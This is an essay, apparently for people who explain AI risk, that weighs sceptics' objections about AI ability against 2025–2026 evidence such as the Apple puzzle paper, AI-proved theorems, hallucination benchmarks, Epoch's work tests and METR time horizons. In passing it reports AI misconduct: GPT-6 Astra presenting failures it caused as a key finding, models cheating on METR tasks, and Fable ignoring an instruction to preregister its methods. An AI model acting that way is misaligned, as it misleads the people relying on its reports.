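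A sceptic whose only point is that AI isn't conscious must either accept that it could still be dangerous or name a dangerous ability that requires feeling. The public's view of therapists and judges suggests where people might look for such an ability. For example, manipulating people might seem to require empathy. But the claim that AI will therefore fail to manipulate people is a prediction, and evidence can count against it.

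A sceptic who thinks AI can never be capable enough to be dangerous without understanding can reject the answer that what matters is what AI can do, because that answer assumes the ability in dispute. The claim that AI wants nothing is about its aims, not its ability. Even if AI wants nothing, a person who used it to design a weapon would supply the motive.

### Apple's puzzles

If AI is limited because it imitates familiar solutions without understanding them, it should fail when a familiar puzzle becomes larger than the examples it has seen. Apple researchers Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) reported such a failure in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested "reasoning models", language models that write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles that could be made steadily larger. They used a simulator to check every move.

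The best known of the four is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 and eight need 255. The researchers analysed 25 attempts per model at each size.

On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better, and on hard ones, both solved almost none. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models wrote out less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. Even when the instructions included the exact procedure, they failed at about the same puzzle size. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, yet it failed a river-crossing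 puzzle with an 11-move solution. Of all the findings, this one fits the parrot view best. The researchers suggested that large examples of the river puzzle are rare on the web, so the training data may have included few of them.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, called the paper "pretty devastating" and wrote that nobody would "solve physics" with systems that can't manage a tower of eight disks. He saw a weakness in the paper, since people also fail at large towers, but he thought they often fail for lack of memory, an excuse that a computer doesn't have. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, was less impressed. The puzzles seemed to him a more thorough version of the trick questions that people had long used to embarrass language models.

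The most widely shared reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing and corrects an arithmetical error in an earlier version. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismissed it as an "error-ridden joke". But its best point is correct. The river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, and Apple's researchers had scored models as failing at it. That invalidates the results for those sizes, but it doesn't explain the failure on the 11-move version, which does have a solution.

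Lawsen also argued that models ran out of room to list the moves. But at ten tokens a move, the 64,000 tokens available would have been enough for 12 disks, and most models had failed before nine. Lawsen answered that the models had cut their lists short. One wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen instead asked for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks, the models nearly always wrote a correct one. However, he ran few trials, and the models may have memorized the program, which is a standard textbook exercise.

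Occasional slips by models that knew what to do would add up over hundreds of moves, but they don't explain the results very well. A model that solves five disks 95% of the time, and slips at a constant rate per move, should still solve nine disks about 43% of the time. Most of the models Apple tested were near zero at nine disks. Either they gave up early, as Lawsen believes, or they lost track as the puzzle grew.

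The Apple researchers described their puzzles as "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks" and wrote only that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers". Their results are good evidence that the models of early 2025 could fail badly at following a procedure they could write out. Whether the barriers were fundamental depended on how later models would perform.

### New mathematics in 2026

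Mathematics is a hard test for the claim that AI only recombines what people have written, because nobody has written down the answer to an open problem. At the start of 2026 the sceptics had a good case. Alberto's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt saying in January that the models were at about the level of a contest problem. In February, *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (The Indian Express, 2026) reported that the Fields medallist Martin Hairer had seen no plausible example of a language model producing "a genuinely new idea and/or concept".

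In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among a given number of points on a flat surface. Mathematicians generally believed that the best known arrangements were close to the limit, but the model found an infinite family of better ones. According to The Indian Express' *When machines do math*, nine outside mathematicians checked the construction and wrote it up, and another then improved on it. The columnist had assumed in 2023 that language models were incapable of original mathematical thinking, and admits that the assumption "has not aged well". The column also covers a counterexample to the 1939 Jacobian conjecture, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge found with Claude Fable 5.

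Larger results came in the autumn. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that in September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. In October the company announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions and a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics, is mathematically sound. On 20 November a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’*, a commentary by the mathematician David Manderscheid, says that proof is roughly 250,000 pages long.

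A sceptic can still object that these proofs recombine known techniques, but most human proofs do too, which was Turing's point about original work. If recombination can settle problems that defeated specialists for 80 years, the objection is no longer a guide to what AI will be unable to do. The argument that readers supply the coherence themselves is weaker still, because some of the proofs exist in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step, however fluent the prose. As late as June, after talking to the mathematician Jim Portegies, Vels (2026) warned in *AI in math* that a model predicts likely symbols and can therefore write a convincing proof that is wrong. That does happen, and OpenAI has retracted some of the 722 mathematics papers it released in the autumn. This risk is a reason to check the proofs, and many of them pass.

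None of this shows that the models understand mathematics. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026) reports that the Fields medallist Terence Tao argued at the symposium in the spring that generating or verifying a proof was the wrong measure of success. He preferred to ask "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions". Manderscheid, in CNA, fears that mathematicians will know that a theorem is true without any idea why, and so won't be able to apply it elsewhere. Both worry mainly about human understanding, and the fact that no person understands a proof doesn't show that the machine doesn't understand it either.

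Tao's measure resembles one that Turing proposed. Turing noted that examiners use spoken exams to find out whether a student really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion", and he suggested testing machines the same way. A model that answered unexpected questions about its own proof would pass. Searle would say that the model still understood nothing, and no theorem could refute that view.

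The results still leave room for doubt about AI's ability. Researchers at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't match the written paper. Their leader, Anders Hansen, thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. One would expect a human author to notice the mismatch. People also chose all these famous problems, and Manderscheid doubts that current models would have asked the questions that led to compressed sensing, the mathematics behind faster MRI scans. Mathematics also suits training on checked answers unusually well, since a proof is either valid or not. Diplomacy and military strategy offer no such check, so success in mathematics is weaker evidence of ability in those fields.

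### The moving standard for intelligence

People often stop calling an ability intelligent once a machine has it, a tendency computer scientists call the AI effect. Turing described an early form of it. He wrote that if you tell a doubter that a machine can do something and explain the method, you "will not make much of an impression", because any mechanical method seems "rather base" to the doubter.

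Bender and Koller's paper illustrated the parrot argument by claiming that no model trained purely on text could correctly complete "Three plus five equals", according to a comment on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*. Piper, in The Argument, complains that people can define human intelligence as whatever AI can't yet do, or as something that requires a body, a definition she thinks would have excluded Stephen Hawking.

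Changing the standard is sometimes reasonable. Many early AI researchers expected that a machine able to play chess well would be intelligent in general. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mostly by searching through huge numbers of positions, and it couldn't do much else. It was sensible to conclude that chess had been a poor test. Someone who now says that solving open problems is also a poor test may be making the same correction, or may equally be protecting a conclusion they would hold whatever happened. One can tell by asking them beforehand which achievement would change their mind.

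People can discuss that question without agreeing on what intelligence is. GeekWire reports that Bender would like people to call ChatGPT a "conversation simulator" and to stop thinking of such systems as intelligent. A communicator can accept her vocabulary and ask which tasks a conversation simulator will never be able to do, and whether an AI would need to do any of them to be dangerous.

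## The objection that AI still fails at simple things

When a communicator asks which task AI will never manage, the sceptic may name something a chatbot got wrong last week. The sceptic reasons that a machine that fails at simple requests will not overpower humanity. This argument relies on AI's performance and needs no theory about words or minds.

### Judging AI by the AI people meet

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes García Martínez's meetings with UK parliamentarians for ControlAI between late 2024 and May 2025. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!", a view she writes is relatively common. She estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI and mostly used it for basic tasks such as help with a speech. These are one lobbyist's impressions, but they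 matter because parliamentarians' votes could decide how the country regulates AI.

Other people form their opinion from AI they never chose to use. García Martínez quotes the journalist Kevin Roose, who sympathises with people who can't imagine AI taking over the world after seeing AI-generated junk all over Facebook or struggling with a clumsy customer service chatbot. The person who told Rethink Priorities in 2023 about Siri's bad dictation was judging AI by a voice assistant that didn't run on a large language model at the time.

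Employers impose AI on people too. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reports a survey of 1,150 US workers by the coaching company BetterUp and a Stanford laboratory. In the previous month, 40% had received "workslop", meaning poor AI-generated work that they or a colleague then had to redo. In an online discussion about campaigning on AI risk, one commenter described managers who order staff to use AI for things it can't do, then hold the staff partly responsible when it fails. The commenter's example was a boss who hears that AI made some consultants 40% more productive, buys everyone a ChatGPT subscription and raises every target by 40%.

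This account is second-hand and comes from one person, but the commenter drew a useful lesson from it. To these workers, a campaigner who says that AI is improving fast sounds like the boss. The commenter summed up their view as AI being mostly a scam that works just well enough for companies to use it as an excuse for layoffs and worse products. People who think this are already hostile to AI companies, but a list of AI's achievements may annoy them.

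It is reasonable to trust experience over advertising. Someone who has used a chatbot fifty times knows something about how it handles ordinary requests. That experience is a poor guide only to what the best systems can do with the hardest requests.

### What the best models still get wrong

The leading models of late 2026 still make plenty of mistakes, so sceptics don't have to rely on examples from cheap or outdated products. One of the most familiar mistakes is the hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering, and allows models to decline to answer. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly, which includes those it answered partially or not at all.

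In autumn 2026, the hallucination rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. It was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), though only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 gave a higher share of correct answers than Astra. The rate is the share of wrong guesses among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, not among all its answers. A model that answers 65 out of 100 questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 59% would guess wrongly on about 21 of the other 35, giving roughly three right answers for every wrong one.

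Gemini 4 Carbon does much better on that measure. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. Carbon scored 54. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as its description implies, Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong, or nearly 13 right answers for each wrong one. The large gap between leading models suggests that developers can greatly reduce guessing. A low rate alone doesn't prove ability, though, because a model that refused every question would score 0%.

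Companies' own figures can look much better. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch page for the earlier GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% later the same day. OpenAI said it had corrected the page to give its best estimate of the model's performance. OpenAI used its own measure, so its figure is not directly comparable with the 59%. But a user who reads "2%" and then catches the model giving a confident wrong answer has a reason to distrust the next number from an AI company.

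The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. For each task, it listed the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task to the AI. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in October that the best two models averaged 65%. They call that "still a failed task", because a person would have to find and fix every mistake, and because the models may have met mostly the easier requirements.

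Some of the failures would embarrass a junior researcher. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a chart with too much information, even though it had been given many examples of Epoch's graphics.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six newer models in November and reached the same verdict, since none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. A sceptic who distrusts benchmarks can fairly point to that gap. Hong and her colleagues had already given reasons for such distrust in October: benchmarks mostly cover work that is easy to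 grade, they often compare AI with earlier AI rather than with people, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them.

Epoch's result is also limited by its choice of tasks. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes tasks once AI can do them, the remaining ones will always make AI look incapable. Epoch also judged AI by the standard of specialist staff, which is far higher than the staffer with the chicken recipes had in mind.

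A slightly older model did even worse on long office projects. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test in which models had to work through thousands of emails, chat messages, transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 did best, but met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable work. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources. These mistakes are harder to notice, so a casual user may overrate a strong model as easily as underrate it.

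### Uneven ability

People tend to acquire skills in a rough order. Someone who can prove a theorem can nearly always count the letters in a word, so a person who fails at the counting probably can't do the proof. Language models acquire skills in a different order. Chatbots that could write working programs used to miscount the r's in "strawberry", partly because they receive text as tokens rather than separate letters. People find the task easy because of how they read, so we can't infer much from that about how hard it is for a machine.

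Researchers call this pattern of strengths and weaknesses "jagged", and it appears even within one job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's AI agents completed, without help, 79% of research tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, 35% of those that involved launching it, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Someone who saw an agent do only the last kind of work would have a low opinion of it.

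The entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick tried Fable 5.2 on a wider range of work for One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He concluded that Fable had almost reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. Fable worked out how to control a small USB keyboard, for which he could find no public instructions, and wrote six games for it on the first try.

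Mollick also asked Fable to find an open question in his field and write a research paper. Fable estimated that new company registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But it ran to 182 pages, because Fable responded to every criticism by adding more analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had also asked Fable to register its methods in advance, but it didn't, and it wrote some of its plans after seeing earlier results.

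Mollick thinks that Fable's weaknesses are now mostly lapses in taste and judgement rather than simple errors or hallucinations. The Artificial Analysis results suggest that this isn't true of every leading model. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes a more basic weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted.

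One failure therefore shows that a system is unreliable at that task, but it reveals very little about the most difficult thing the system can do. A communicator who cites this year's mathematical proofs as evidence that AI could run a government is generalizing too far from a success, as the staffer did from a failure.

A careful sceptic can reply that how dangerous an AI is depends on its weak points. Taking over the world would presumably require a long series of actions, and one stupid mistake could ruin the plan. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 13% chance of completing 200 steps without a mistake. This is a good argument against expecting today's models to carry out such a plan.

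The calculation holds only if the system can't notice a mistake and try again. Software agents often can, and some kinds of harm need only one success in many attempts, as when a criminal uses AI to attack a thousand companies. Retrying helps less with a secret plan, because a single mistake might alert people. The objection therefore counts against a particular route to catastrophe only if that route depends on something AI does badly and will continue to do badly.

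Incompetence is also not always reassuring, because a system that is brilliant at engineering but misunderstands its instructions could do more damage than one that is mediocre at both. Mowshowitz calls Astra's mix of high intelligence and low wisdom a "nightmare combination" when AI is starting to automate AI research.

### Free products and frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and many people have never used one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed only paid plans when announcing access to the model in ChatGPT. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 is available on all paid Claude plans. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedicine must apply for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model without all of Fable's safeguards. The price of access is not high, though,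 as an OpenAI researcher quoted by Mowshowitz points out that $20 a month now buys access to GPT-6.2 Astra.

But paying might not change the staffer's mind. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz writes that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5, the model below it, for "a thousand household uses". He recommends Fable for difficult, complex or long tasks. A more capable chatbot can't improve much on a decent chicken recipe, so people who make only simple requests may not notice years of progress.

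Cost widens the gap between the AI most people encounter and the most capable models. In the office-project test that The Decoder covered, the price per task ranged from about $0.04 for the cheapest model to over $31 for Fable 5. A company that answers thousands of routine customer questions a day has an obvious reason to choose one of the cheaper models, and its customers then judge AI by that model's answers.

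People also usually see a single copy of an AI work for a few seconds, while developers can run large teams of copies for days. According to Hindustan Times, an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design an operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 copies working around the clock for eight days, and produced a system that starts up on a laptop, with windows, a login screen and an installer. This is the company's own showcase, and it doesn't show how often such projects fail, but it differs greatly from what a person sees when typing a question into a free chatbot.

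"You're using the wrong version" is therefore often true, but it can sound like an excuse. If a communicator blames every failure on the version, no failure could count against AI. Communicators can answer more honestly by citing Epoch's results, which show that the best models also fail, but at harder things.

### Showing people what AI can do

Many communicators would rather show doubters what AI can do than describe it. García Martínez often jokes that one robot doing a backflip gives people more of a gut feeling for the coming changes than any polished pitch. She may be right, but a backflip is poor evidence about the abilities that matter for existential risk, such as planning and research, so anyone it convinced would be convinced for a bad reason.

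Her experience with language models is less encouraging. She writes that people who had asked ChatGPT for a speech in their own style were often surprised by the result, but they were still far from grasping what more general AI would mean. She thinks concrete examples of worrying AI behaviour help, "even if only partially". These are her impressions. About a third of the lawmakers she met publicly backed ControlAI's campaign, but they had heard the whole briefing, so that figure doesn't isolate the effect of the examples.

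Heavy users of AI rated its abilities higher in YouGov's July 2026 poll, which is weak, indirect support for showing people what AI can do. Using AI may have raised their opinion of it, or people who already thought well of it may have used it more. Even if use does change minds, a five-minute demonstration may not have the same effect as months of use.

The choice of example also matters. Mollick asked Fable for "the most impressive thing" he could share, with a "visceral impact", and it made a video from that single prompt. A sceptic should discount any demonstration chosen to impress. Letting the listener choose the request removes that problem but makes failure more likely. OpenAI estimates that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so a listener who picked such tasks at random would see more failures than successes. PauseAI advises starting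 with AI that people have already met, but this carries a similar risk, since one of its examples, AI in customer service, is among the things that put people off.

Another technique is to give the same request to two models released two years apart and show the answers side by side. It suits people who tried a chatbot once, were disappointed and never went back, because it shows them that their information is out of date. This reasoning is plausible, but measuring the technique's effect would take a pre/post survey with a control group that saw only the newer answer. Communicators could also easily rig the comparison by choosing a request on which the older model did unusually badly. And workers whose bosses keep promising that AI is about to get better may be tired of hearing about progress.

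Examples from a listener's own job are attractive because the listener can judge the quality without trusting anyone. Mollick, who assesses business plans for a living, asked Fable to devise a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year. He would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the result. But specialists are also the most likely to spot mistakes. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to automate his own job in February 2026. Epoch AI counted a task as complete only if Ho would want to use the result, and the AI failed every task. Ho still forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. Neither he nor Mollick began as a typical doubter, so their anecdotes illustrate what experts notice but are poor evidence of what would persuade a sceptic.

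A failed demonstration can weaken a communicator's case more than a successful one strengthens it, even with a fair-minded listener. Suppose the communicator claims that AI does a task correctly 90% of the time, and the listener thinks the figure is 20%. A success is 4.5 times as likely if the communicator is right (90% against 20%), but a failure is eight times as likely if the listener is right (80% against 10%), so one failure should shift the listener's view more than one success would.

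Claiming less reverses this. If the communicator says that AI succeeds 60% of the time, a success is three-to-one evidence for the communicator's view, while a failure is only two-to-one evidence for the listener's. A communicator who warns beforehand that the model may well make a specific mistake therefore has much less to lose when it does.

Old examples carry a similar danger. García Martínez advises communicators to look for new studies to keep their examples current. An AI-written speech in the style of a particular politician may have surprised that politician in early 2025, but someone who now sees it presented as a frontier achievement could reasonably conclude that AI has done nothing more impressive since.

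## The objection that progress is slow or about to stall

People who grant that AI has improved may still doubt that it will improve enough to be dangerous. Some think dangerous AI is decades away, and others expect developers to run out of data, money or ideas. Still others think that AI investment is a bubble, or that offices and governments will take a generation to adopt new AI systems. A person can hold one of these views and reject another. An investor could think AI shares are overpriced, for example, and still expect superintelligence within ten years.

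### Overpopulation on Mars

The computer scientist Andrew Ng reportedly said in 2015 that worrying about existential risk from AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison allows for dangerous AI one day, since Mars could eventually become overpopulated. Ng's point is that many steps have to come first, and that anyone working on the problem now has to guess what it will look like.

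Brookings' commentary *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) accepts that building superintelligence before researchers learn how to give it safe goals would be extremely risky. But it argues that policymakers should spend most of their effort on more urgent harms, because such systems are far off. It quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who expected human-level AI to take "years, maybe decades" and thought researchers had always underestimated the difficulty.

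Part of the case that progress is slow soon became outdated and is no longer a good reason to wait. In July 2025, Brookings saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research as well as an ordinary human technician. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These are a company's estimates of its own product, and the agents still failed at most of the tasks.

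### The enthusiasts' record

Some of the sceptics' best evidence comes from AI researchers' own failed predictions. The researchers who coined the term "artificial intelligence" told a funder that ten men working for two months in 1956 would make "a significant advance" in areas such as language and creativity, according to Obsolete's *In Defense of "Artificial Intelligence"*. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Disappointed funders cut their support in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and the field shrank both times.

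Later predictions also failed. According to Brookings, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outdo them in five years or perhaps ten, but hospitals still employ them. A collection of such forecasts compiled by the Forecasting Research Institute includes one from December 2024, when Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, which has also passed.

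This record is a good reason to discount confident dates, especially from people with AI to sell, but it is weaker evidence that the predicted thing will never happen. Simon and Newell's chess prediction took four times as long to come true as they expected, but a sceptic who said in 1968 that it never would was still wrong. The early forecasters also relied on intuition about how hard it would be to make machines think, because they had no series of measurements to extrapolate from.

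### How METR measures progress

METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, now publishes the most widely used series of measurements of AI progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced its central measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on each task. Each model then attempts each task, usually six times. Researchers fit a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises, and find the task length at which that chance is 50% or 80%.

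People easily misread the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds, it is usually several times faster than a person, so it doesn't work for two hours. It also can't do everything a person can do in two hours. The tasks come mostly from computing, and the human times are those of a capable newcomer rather than someone who knows the project.

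Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these figures from METR's data file. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

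The ranges are wide partly because only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took a person 16 hours or more. The estimates also depend on how METR counts cheating by the model. According to Metavert, METR got about 11 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR endorsed none of these estimates.

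METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours with 50% success, up from about one hour in March 2025. They estimated that this task length was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR (2026) had calculated in January that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

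The ARC-AGI tests measure how well a system works out unfamiliar rules from very little information. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025. Mowshowitz quotes a score of 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. ARC-AGI-3 puts the player in small games without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%. Eight months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% and Astra 70.3% on the standard setup, and Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

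These scores are evidence against the view that AI improves only at tasks it has met many times. But they don't measure learning alone, because developers can prepare a model for a test's style once they have seen it. Astra's two scores also differ by 30 points, which shows how much results depend on the software around a model.

### Criticism of METR's tasks

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's graph is beyond repair. A computer must be able to score the tasks, which excludes much of the judgement in real work, and few of the tasks penalise a single mistake. In METR's original paper, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. About a third of the tasks in METR's largest set had public solutions that models might have memorised. Witkin estimates that METR had roughly three human timings per task. They came from contractors who were paid by the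 hour and whom METR's staff mostly found through their professional networks. On problems from METR's own code, its engineers worked 5 to 18 times as fast as these contractors.

METR's defenders reply that the trend is what matters. If all of METR's human completion times were ten times too long, the doubling time would stay the same and each milestone would arrive 3.3 doublings later, which is about two years at the seven-month pace and one year at the 3.6-month pace. Witkin answers that the errors probably differ between tasks. Specialists may save far more time on long tasks than on short ones, which would make the true curve flatter. This is his best point, but he doesn't estimate how much flatter.

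Records of real work give sceptics stronger evidence. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data that Google and OpenAI released about their own staff's use of AI. He finds that AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment in AI's favour, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's scale were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, so the trend may also be weaker in real work.

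Some of the gap depends on whose working time is used to measure task length. If specialists work 5 to 18 times as fast as METR's contractors, OpenAI's 33-fold gap shrinks to between twofold and sevenfold. The success rate chosen also matters. OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time only on short tasks, but they complete nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours. A sceptic who cites 16 minutes may therefore be describing the same agents as a communicator who cites several hours.

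METR's newer tests support part of the criticism. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found that progress sped up on three of four measures. Those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The fourth measure, which did not show the speedup, was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

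The measurements rule out a general stall up to late 2026, but they don't show that AI's judgement is improving as fast as its programming. A communicator who says "AI can now do 27 hours of work" leaves out that the figure is for a 50% success rate, applies to a particular kind of task, and counts the hours a newcomer would need.

### Limits of data, money and method

The argument that progress will stall starts from how language models used to improve. For years, developers mainly trained larger networks on more text with more computing power. Progress by size alone has to slow down at some point, because each gain cost several times as much as the one before and there is only so much good human writing. If one model costs $1 billion to train and each new generation costs ten times as much, the third generation after it would cost $1 trillion.

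By 2025 many researchers thought progress from scaling would soon stall. Brookings cites a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of 475 researchers thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. This is good evidence against relying on scale, but little evidence about when general intelligence will arrive, because a researcher could give that answer and still expect a new method to succeed within five years.

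OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 seemed to confirm the doubts, because many users had expected a leap and got a modest improvement. tdo (2025) posted METR's figures in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, against 1 hour 50 minutes for the previous best model, and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, against 20. Another user compared these figures with AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress whose curve reached four hours at 80% by the end of 2025. The user couldn't see how any model would reach eight times GPT-5's figure that year.

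The user was right about 2025. GPT-5.2 ended the year at 66 minutes. But Mythos Preview passed three hours the following spring, so the scenario's predictions had been some months too early, which had looked like the end of fast progress.

People who argued that AI progress had hit a wall also missed a change of method. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) point out that the gains of 2025 came largely from using reinforcement learning to improve models' reasoning, rather than from bigger training runs. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, the best score rose from about 5% to about 25% between January and October.

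In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus credits much of the later improvement to conventional software that models now use, such as programs that run and check code. He thinks this vindicates his claim that scaling alone would stop working. He may be right about the cause, but a limit on scaling offers little protection if developers have already found another way to improve their models.

The new methods could reach limits of their own, particularly in work that nobody can check automatically. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic examining its data and reported no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR had little confidence in that conclusion because it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the visit. METR's *Independent Assessment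 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check the conclusion themselves.

### What forecasters expected

In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute collects dated predictions that it can later score. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, as well as 60 superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public. The members of the public are mostly unusually engaged participants from earlier studies, and the institute weights this group to resemble the US population.

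The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth wave of its panel survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Two questions used METR's 80% time horizon for software tasks.

| Group | Median for the best horizon by the end of 2026 | Median year for eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
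| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |

The longest time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, which already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year.

The later dates are stranger. Going from three hours to eight takes only 1.4 doublings, or about ten months at METR's older pace of one doubling every seven months. The public's median dates for the two are ten years apart, and the experts' are at least three years apart. The medians come from separate questions, and perhaps no single respondent gave both, but together they imply a drastic slowdown just after very fast growth.

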